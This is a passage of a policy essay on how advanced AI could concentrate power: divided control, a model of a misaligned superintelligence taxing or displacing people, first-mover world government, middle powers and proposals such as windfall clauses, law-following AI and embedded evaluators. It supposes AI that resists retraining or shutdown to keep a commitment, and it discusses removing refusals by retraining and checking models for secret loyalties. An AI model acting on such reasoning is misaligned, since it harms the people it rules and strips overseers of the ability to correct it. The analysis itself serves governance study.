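A country may be able to defeat every rival even if no one person could defeat the country. In 1946 President Truman led the only country with nuclear weapons, but he could not have used them to stay in office, because he needed crews to obey him and Congress to pay those crews. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore holds only if a few people control the superintelligence.

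Dividing control could break that link. Suppose five officials hold keys to the system and any three can direct it. If each has a 10 percent chance of going along with an illegal order, independently of the others, the chance that at least three would do so is less than 1 percent. But if the president chose all five for their loyalty, they would probably all agree, and dividing the keys would add little protection.

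The division would also have to cover every means of control. Five keyholders offer no protection if one engineer can secretly retrain the system, or if all five rely on the system itself to check whether an order is legal. A race discourages such division, because each extra keyholder can slow the project and is one more person a spy could bribe.

Control is easier to divide under economic dominance than in a single military system. Katzke and Futerman limit their argument to a sudden military advantage, and expect other countries to keep up if the gains from AI come gradually. If a country did outgrow the rest of the world through hundreds of competing companies, no one person would command its whole economy. But if the country had to stop its technology from spreading abroad, as Davidson expects, the officials who decided what every company could sell abroad would gain a great deal of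 power.

Checks inside a country also mainly protect people who have a voice there, which Indians under British rule did not.

### A ruler's interest in its subjects

The second argument for benign dominance doesn't require the ruler to be good. The economist Mancur Olson compared a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a bandit who settles down and robs the same people every year. The settled bandit gets more by taking only part of what people produce, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing. Olson called this stake in other people's output an encompassing interest.

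Suppose a country's output is 100(1 − *t*) when the tax rate is *t*. The ruler's revenue is then 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is highest at a rate of 50 percent.

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left for subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler also has reason to pay for some public services. Suppose courts costing 8 raised the output the country would produce without taxes from 100 to 140. Revenue at the same tax rate would rise from 25 to 35, so the ruler would gain 2 after paying for the courts. If the courts cost 12, the ruler would refuse to fund them, even though output under the tax would rise by 20.

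A selfish ruler is therefore much better than a roving bandit but much worse than a good government. In 1996 Olson and Martin McGuire showed that rulers take less if they also earn income in the economy they tax. If a ruling majority earns a fifth of all income after tax, its best tax rate in this example falls to 37.5 percent. If it earns half, its best rate is zero, because it would lose as much from lower output as it gained from the tax.

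This is a good argument for democracy at home, but it is much less reassuring to foreigners. A majority of American voters earns a large share of American income but only a small share of Brazilian income. If the United States could tax Brazil, those voters would gain most from a rate close to the selfish ruler's 50 percent.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies Olson's idea to a superintelligence. Thompson models a misaligned AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants resources such as zinc to make paperclips. He first assumes that people are strong enough to punish the AI for stealing, then removes their protections from the model.

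In one case, the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals. People can flee to a rival that takes less, so the AI limits what it takes. In another, the AI has only one chance to steal. People then produce just enough to live on, and if the AI wants more, it has to pay them in advance.

The encompassing interest matters when people have nowhere to flee and the AI expects to rule them for a long time. The AI can take *S* this year and only *s* in every later year, or it can take a moderate *T* every year. If δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's, the AI prefers to tax when

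δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

For example, if *S* is 80, *s* is 5 and *T* is 30, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would easily be this patient, because it has no natural lifespan.

A human ruler, such as a president with two years left in office or a dictator who fears a coup, may prefer to take 80 now. But most human rulers care at least a little about other people, unlike Thompson's AI. Thompson adds that even a selfish AI might limit itself with a fixed tax schedule or legal procedures, because people produce more when they expect to keep some of what they make. Barzel and Kiser gave a similar explanation for why medieval kings let taxpayers vote.

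### When machines produce nearly everything

The encompassing interest is weak if the ruler hardly needs what its subjects produce. Suppose machines bring the ruler 9,975 a year and taxes on people bring in at most 25. The ruler's best tax rate is still 50 percent, but a ruler who destroyed the human economy would lose only 0.25 percent of its income. Fear of revolt or hatred of a minority could easily outweigh that loss.

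People might even limit a ruler's revenue, because they use land, water and electricity. If the people of a region pay 25 in tax and robot factories on the same land would bring in 60, the ruler gains 35 by clearing the region of people.

Thompson answers that people would still have a comparative advantage in some work. Even if the AI could mine zinc better than people can, it might gain more by doing something harder, such as engineering for interstellar travel, and leaving the mining to them. This is true as long as the AI's time is scarce. But if a robot costs $1 an hour to run and does a miner's job, nobody will pay a miner more than $1 an hour, even if he needs $3 an hour for food and rent. Comparative advantage means both sides can gain from trade, but people may not gain enough to live on.

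Thompson also briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might still harm them, for example through pollution, and he suggests that people could pay it to stop. They would need to offer something it wanted, which is difficult if it already supplies itself. A human ruler in the same position might protect people out of kindness or a wish for their admiration, but neither motive comes from an encompassing interest.

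### A first mover as world government

Forethought describes how the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it. Its builders have to decide whose instructions the AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI soon leads to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate more than 99 percent of the economy, disarm every army without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The board could still give some of its power to others, but nobody could force it to. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and thinks it is more likely if the intelligence explosion is fast, lasts a long time and doesn't depend on outside suppliers.

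Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a government of the whole world, partly because of how many people each would represent. Moving from one ruler to 100 million citizens multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it only by about ten. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

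This way of counting makes sense for bringing a variety of moral views into the government, but less sense as a test of who may rule whom, because the last tenfold increase includes more than seven billion people who couldn't vote for the government they would live under. Forethought proposes giving outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty, partly because frightened countries might otherwise steal the AI or attack the project.

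### Middle powers and the permanent periphery

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which have advanced economies but depend on American companies for the best AI. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht fears that they and most other countries could settle into a position where they keep getting richer and healthier, but more slowly than the countries with the best AI, and have no say in what those countries do.

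American restrictions in 2026 are an early sign of this. Leicht reports that Anthropic's Mythos model initially went to no foreign firms or governments, and that the American government intervened when the company wanted to expand access. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. The Trump administration later used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off global access to another model, Claude Fable 5. A two-month lead may matter little at today's pace of progress, but it would matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion.

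Leicht advises middle powers not to build their own AI behind trade barriers, because companies that had to use second-best AI would lose customers abroad and then need protection themselves. He would rather they host American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, and specialise in things the AI economy can't do without, such as chip-making machines or robot factories. This means accepting deep dependence on American technology. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) are more hopeful and argue that middle powers can even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

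In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Davidson agrees that the middle powers should not build frontier AI themselves, but he wants them to bargain harder. The United States needs their chips and diplomatic support to beat China. If it denied them its best AI, they could threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. They could also demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement.

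Access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers relevant, because most of the factories and skilled workers that AI would work with are outside the United States. But the threat to help China would be hard to believe, because carrying it out would strengthen the government many of these democracies fear most. Davidson also accepts that the idea is far outside current political debate.

If bargaining failed, middle powers would instead press the United States to build superintelligence that refused to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still outgrow them, perhaps until it produced 99 percent of world output, but their citizens could be rich and free.

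In the plan, which Forethought published, Davidson lists reasons for and against keeping middle powers strong. Other democracies would remain if American democracy failed, and countries could try different political systems. But more independent powers could lead to more wars, speed up races to build dangerous technology and make bioweapons harder to control.

### Wealth without self-government

People could become richer even as their country's share of world output shrank to almost nothing. Countries other than the United States now produce about $90 trillion a year. If they kept producing that much, the United States would reach 99 percent of world output when its economy was about 300 times its present size. That would take just over eight years if the US economy doubled every year. Nobody abroad would have to become poorer for this to happen.

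The leader could also reach a 99 percent share while the rest of the world became much poorer. If world output grew only tenfold, to $1,200 trillion, the rest of the world would have $12 trillion, and its average income would fall by 87 percent. Whether foreigners become rich therefore depends on how fast their own economies grow and on whether the leader leaves them enough land, energy and materials.

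Prosperity is possible without self-government, as in Oman and in Hong Kong under British rule. By the time that rule ended in 1997, income per head in Hong Kong was about as high as in Britain. But London had always appointed the governor, and residents first elected some of their legislators directly in 1991.

Someone who cares only about living standards might accept such an arrangement. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit would object that people are not free if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A practical objection is that people who can't influence the government that controls their supply of AI can't stop it from cutting off that supply.

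A country could lose much of its self-government while keeping its elections and courts. Suppose its parliament taxes the profits of an American AI company, the company threatens to stop supplying the AI that runs the country's hospitals, and parliament repeals the tax. The company has not attacked or overthrown the government, so a superintelligence that refused only to do those things might not object.

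### Whether a dominant country can make a believable promise

Countries have often broken promises to weaker ones. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy for 50 years from 1997. In 2020 it imposed a national security law, and in 2021 it cut the share of directly elected seats in the legislature from half to 20 of 90.

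Democracies have done the same. The United States promised the Black Hills to the Lakota in an 1868 treaty, but Congress took the land in 1877, after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the Lakota were owed compensation.

A promise doesn't require trust if whoever makes it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, which was the strength of the English settlement of 1688. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal lacks this protection, which is its main weakness. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would promise not to interfere in other countries, but by then those countries would be losing the power to punish it for breaking its word. Davidson advises middle powers to press for commitments early, because they will have less leverage as the United States pulls ahead.

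In Davidson's optimistic case, the United States would give up little by making the promise. It has no great wish to conquer Britain or Japan, and in return they would cooperate and its data centres would be safe from attack. But a later government might want something from them that the present one does not, just as Congress came to want the Black Hills after gold was found there.

Building the promise into a superintelligence would in principle bind later governments too. To guarantee the promise, the system would have to keep it even if the United States tried to retrain the system, turn it off, build a stronger one, change the law or bomb the data centres. Davidson calls this an "insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". American voters would permanently give up military and political power to a machine to protect foreigners, and they couldn't correct the machine if it turned out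 to have other faults.

Other countries would also struggle to verify the promise. Inspectors would have to know not only how the developers trained the system but also that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it. Davidson compares judging this to predicting who would win a civil war.

A weaker commitment could still be useful. If the United States needed two years to replace the system and other countries could see it doing so, they would have two years to respond. But they would need something to respond with, such as control over chip supplies or nuclear weapons of their own.

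Davidson thinks that in practice people would hand over control gradually, with no clear point at which the handover became irreversible. Other countries would not know when the promise had become binding and might give up their leverage too soon.

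## Proposals for limiting a first mover's power

A country's own citizens face the same timing problem as the middle powers. It is easiest for them to limit a first mover before it pulls ahead, but at that point the danger still looks remote. Early action against an intelligence explosion also worked better than late action in RAND's simulations.

Some proposals would share out the income from advanced AI, some would share out the systems themselves, and others would restrict what the owners can do. All of them give power to the people who carry them out, such as fund managers or inspectors.

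| Proposal | Feedback or dependence it interrupts | Who must agree | When it must be in place | Who could gain too much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI income | People's dependence on wages; some reinvestment in hardware | The legislature | Before companies can resist collection | The few companies that pay most of it |
| Public equity fund | People's dependence on wages | The legislature, or shareholders if voluntary | Before the largest gains in value | Whoever votes the fund's shares |
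| Windfall clause | People's dependence on wages | Each company | Before anyone knows which company will win | Whoever distributes the money |
| Several developers | One company's feedback from research and hardware | Competition authorities and legislatures | Before a monopoly forms | A cartel of the survivors |
| Wider access and shared compute | Other people's dependence on the leader's systems | Developers, or a legislature that pays | Before the leader withholds its best models | Whoever decides who gets access |
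| International project | The race between states | The leading governments | Before one state expects to win alone | The project's council |
| Law-following AI | A ruler's freedom from people who might refuse | Developers and their customers, above all armies | Before armies and ministries rely on AI | Whoever trains the systems and interprets the law for them |
| Embedded evaluators | The public's dependence on companies for information | Each company, or a legislature | Before secret systems are far ahead | Evaluators who know several companies' secrets |
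| Overseers with their own AI | Legislatures' and courts' dependence on the executive | The legislature and its suppliers | When the executive begins to rely on AI | The overseers |
| Nationalisation | The state's dependence on a company | The legislature, and courts if owners sue | While the state can still enforce it | The executive |

### Sharing the income

A tax on AI income could replace the revenue that governments lose as wages fall. It could also slow the hardware feedback in RAND's model, in which a leader turns income into data centres. If a company earned $1 trillion and reinvested half of what it kept, a 40 percent tax would cut its investment from $500 billion to $300 billion. The effect would be much smaller if the company could deduct its investment from its taxable profit, as American companies can with most equipment. And if the government spent the revenue on its own data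 centres, the country's lead over others might not shrink.

In his article for Mint, Basu proposes a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people below a certain income. He fears that a handful of them could use AI to end democracy, and he wants to curb their power as well as their fortunes. A wealth tax may not do much to loosen a founder's control of a company. A founder who owed 2 percent a year on $30 billion of shares could raise the $600 million by selling ordinary shares and keeping the special ones that carry most of the votes.

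A government could also take shares in the companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent levy on AI companies, payable in shares. He argued that the companies had built their systems on the work of the public's writers and artists, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a smaller plan, in which six large companies would each hand over 5 percent.

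Altman's fund would start with about $800 billion of shares and spend them down. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, calculate that selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade if prices rose 10 percent a year. That averages about $410 a year for each American. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, whose investment returns now contribute more to the Norwegian budget than oil earnings do.

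Even a larger stake pays modest sums unless AI profits become enormous. If AI companies earned $3 trillion a year and paid all of it out as dividends, a public fund holding 10 percent of their shares would receive $300 billion, or about $880 for each of 340 million Americans. If the companies reinvested half their profit, each person would get about $440. For the fund to pay everyone $20,000 a year, the companies would have to earn and pay out $68 trillion a year, more than twice what the United States now produces.

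The people who receive the money also get no vote over the systems. The fund owns the shares, and with 10 percent of the votes it can't outvote the other shareholders. Even a majority of shareholders normally chooses only the directors. The directors appoint the managers, who decide whose orders the AI will follow. A citizen could therefore receive a dividend from a company whose AI was monitoring her messages and have no more say over the monitoring than someone who received nothing.

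Sanders's bill would give the government voting rights and board seats at AI companies, and a seven-member commission would oversee the fund, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, which summarises a report by Congress's research service. Control would move from the founders towards whoever could appoint a majority of the commissioners. The owners could also challenge the transfer of the stake in court. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, values the stake at $7 trillion, so if judges ordered full compensation, the government would owe more than a year of federal revenue.

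In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that the plan would give the government both control of these companies and a reason to make sure they never fail. The second concern applies even to a fund without voting rights, because a government that relies partly on a company's dividends loses some of that income when it fines the company or helps a competitor.

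*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI developers commit in advance to give away part of any profits that are extreme relative to world output. For example, a company might promise a fifth of any profit above a threshold of 1 percent of world output, currently about $1.2 trillion. If it made $3 trillion in profit, it would owe $360 billion, or about $44 for each person on Earth.

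Such a promise costs little to make early, because a company pays only if it becomes richer than any company has ever been. A company that is already ahead has much less reason to sign. The promise is also a contract, so it depends on whether courts can make the richest company in the world pay.

Anthropic made a similar voluntary commitment in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), committing 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline. The fund may make donations or direct payments to people, but it may not use the shares for lobbying or political giving.

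Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that the company has not explained how it will calculate these increases. If the company's value rose tenfold, the fund could reach 41 percent if each step were half the original baseline (18 steps), but only 15 percent if each step were half the value at the previous step (five steps). Anthropic also owns the fund outright and hasn't said who will govern it, so for now the recipients would depend on the company's goodwill.

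### Sharing the systems

Governments could keep several developers at the frontier by blocking mergers, buying from more than one supplier, or limiting any company's share of AI chips. A limit of 25 percent would leave room for at least four companies. Rivals could then automate their own research and check one another's claims. But Carvalho's worry would remain, because four companies that don't need workers would give workers no more leverage than one would. The four might also agree to keep out a fifth.

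Wider access to the models would give journalists, opposition parties and small countries some of the first mover's abilities. Publishing the weights is the surest way to provide that access, because the developer then can't cut off its critics. But terrorists would also have access that the developer couldn't revoke, and anyone with the weights can train away the model's safeguards.

The danger grows with the number of people who have an unrestricted system. Suppose each holder has a 1 percent chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe, independently of the others. The yearly risk of a catastrophe is then about 10 percent with ten holders and 63 percent with a hundred. This estimate leaves out the benefit to defenders. Amodei (2026) expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools against AI that others misuse (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Defence can probably keep up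 with some threats better than others, since a company can repair its software in a day but getting a new vaccine to a population takes longer.

A compromise is for the developer to offer strong models only through its own servers and reserve the most dangerous abilities for vetted users. This limits misuse but lets the developer cut off anyone it dislikes. An independent body could vet users instead, though it would then have a similar power.

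Shared compute would help people who can't afford their own data centres. Since 2024 the US National Science Foundation has led a pilot programme that gives researchers computing time, some of it supplied by companies. This helps outsiders study AI, but the allocations are far too small to build a competitor to the leading models.

An international project, such as Forethought's proposed coalition of democracies, would share control among governments. It could end the race among its members, but it would put the most advanced AI in a single project. If a majority on its council abused their position, no other project could resist them. Governments would have to agree to the project while each still thought it might lose the race, because a government that expects to win has little reason to share.

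### AI that follows the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse orders that break the law. The agents would have to refuse such orders from everyone, including their owner and the head of state, who are best placed to misuse them. For example, a governor might order an AI system to delete her opponents from the voter register. A system loyal to her office would do it, while a law-following one would refuse but still carry out her lawful orders, however unpopular.

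AI systems that refuse illegal orders would restore some of the protection that societies now get from soldiers and officials who can say no. Building them also requires less of developers than giving AI good moral judgement, since people who disagree about morality can often agree on what a statute forbids.

The law is often unclear, however, and an army can't use a system that stops in every battle to resolve legal questions. Developers could have the system refuse only orders that plainly break the law, such as orders to attack the legislature or defy a final court ruling, and record doubtful orders for a judge to review later. The developers would still decide which violations counted as plain. A ruler with a majority could also change the law first, as Orbán's alliance did with Hungary's constitution, and the system would then obey.

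Retraining is a more direct way around the protection, since researchers have repeatedly removed models' refusals with a small amount of further training. The rule therefore depends on controlling who may train the system. A country could require approval from the developer, the legislature and a court before anyone changed a military model. 80,000 Hours thinks that security inside companies and audits of how models behave are fairly promising ways to stop people from training AI to serve themselves, but warns that people in authority might remove such safeguards once they become inconvenient.

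### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders can't tell whether a company has trained its AI to follow the law if the company controls all the evidence. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and access like that of their own risk staff. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. The company could remove sensitive information from their reports, but it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman said OpenAI would adopt the same kind of access.

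Despite their pledges, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in negotiations on 5 October, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

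Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm it already ran a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should inspect a company they have other significant business with.

Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Six METR employees received office space, hardware and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) adds that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Employees may not share customer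 data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at the company for four months. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. In a later essay, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says neither company has fully delivered it.

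Outside reviewers can still give the public new information. After an earlier review, separate from the embedded work, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had said in September that it found no sustained twofold speedup, though METR and Anthropic may have measured different things. Anthropic removed much of the report's detail, partly to avoid showing competitors how to speed up, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

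These evaluators mostly look for AI that disobeys its developer. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether training encouraged models to work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the company would notice. A system that obeyed an executive who wanted to seize power could pass that test. To detect this, evaluators would also have to look for secret loyalties and check who can retrain the models, what the company's AI does for managers, and whether anyone has turned off record-keeping.

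Evaluators would have to do this with imperfect methods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a researcher said it is very difficult to make test results meaningful outside the settings tested. The profession is also small enough that power could become concentrated within it. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one nonprofit could learn the secrets of two leading developers.

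A company's employees may also be afraid to help outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for how they handled sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. In November Amodei proposed that federal law require embedded evaluators, independent audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked, would have overridden significant parts of state law. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin objected that the bill also seemed to make it very hard for the executive branch to block a company's system.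 Companies that help write their own rules can weaken them in ways few legislators will notice, which is a reason for legislators to have their own expert help.

### Overseers with their own AI

Legislatures, courts and auditors could use AI to monitor how ministries and companies use theirs. An audit office could have its own system read every contract a ministry signed and question the ministry's system about the reasons for each one. The office would need a budget from the legislature and an AI supplier that does not also serve the ministry.

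The overseers would also need models as capable as the executive's. If auditors received each new model four months after the executive, and capability doubled every three months, their models would always be about 40 percent as capable as the executive's. A law could forbid ministries to use a model until the auditors had an equally good one. Generals would object to waiting during a war, and an exception for emergencies would exempt the systems that matter most in a coup.

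Overseers need their own computers as well as AI models. When Senate staff investigated the CIA's treatment of prisoners, they had to read the documents on computers at a CIA site. In 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed the staff's files. An audit office that ran its AI in the executive's data centres would face the same risk.

A legislature with a powerful AI could misuse it too, for example by searching through the private lives of judges or members of the minority party. Giving the minority party its own access would reduce this danger, but more people could then leak or misuse the system.

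### Nationalisation

If a government took over the leading AI company, the company's executives could no longer threaten to withhold its systems. Voters could also replace the people in charge, which they can't do with a private board. An American president would probably need Congress's approval for such a takeover. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them.

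If a ministry owned the leading AI company, the executive would control the AI, the army and perhaps the state's main source of income. In 1946 the US Congress tried to divide power over atomic energy by transferring it from the army to a commission of five civilians, overseen by a congressional committee. The president still decided whether to use the bombs. The commission also had to promote nuclear power while regulating its safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974 after complaints that it was too lenient. The ministry would have a similar conflict, since safety rules would slow its own project.

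Private control keeps the company separate from the executive, so each can expose the other's abuses, but it also leaves a few unelected founders and directors in charge of systems that affect everyone. Nationalisation would move their decisions to the executive, which may be able to use the AI to avoid the next election.

A golden share is a compromise that gives a government special governance rights in a company without putting it in charge of the whole business. The American government received one when it allowed Nippon Steel to buy US Steel. In an AI company, a golden share could let the government veto mergers or changes to who may retrain the systems, while managers ran everything else. If the president alone held the share, he could demand favours in return for his consent. Sharing the veto with the legislature would make it harder to abuse, but slower to use against a fast-moving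 company.

### The rival state

The main objection to limiting a first mover is that a rival state may accept no limits and take the lead. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development partly for this reason, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Protecting their constitution would help Americans little if a foreign dictatorship could then impose its will on them.

But many of the proposals would barely slow the leader. A dividend changes who receives the profits, and law-following training or an auditor's AI costs a small part of a frontier developer's budget. A heavy tax on reinvestment would slow the leader more, and Amodei's speed limits would slow it most, because they act directly on the research feedback that RAND represents with λx. The speed limits would also require competing companies to coordinate, which he thinks would need an exemption from antitrust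 law. Companies allowed to agree on the pace of research would also have an easy opportunity to fix prices.

Slowing down shortens a developer's lead. If the leader is seven months ahead and safety reviews delay it by three months a year, a rival that keeps its pace will catch up in two years and four months. If the rival partly depends on copying the leader, as ChinaTalk argues Chinese developers do, it slows down too and the lead lasts longer.

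Amodei replies, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models. These measures would gain time but also widen the leader's advantage over everyone it excluded, so domestic limits would have to contain more power.

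Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. People who would favour such a pause object only to pausing alone, and an agreement with China would meet that objection. Those who would still oppose it do so mainly because they value the benefits of AI or trust developers to build it safely, rather than because of a rival state.

Amodei suggests an agreement with China to set a speed limit on self-improving AI. He compares it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles from 1972, but he calls such a limit barely possible. Under SALT, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellites can also find data centres, but they can't show whether the AI inside is designing its successor.
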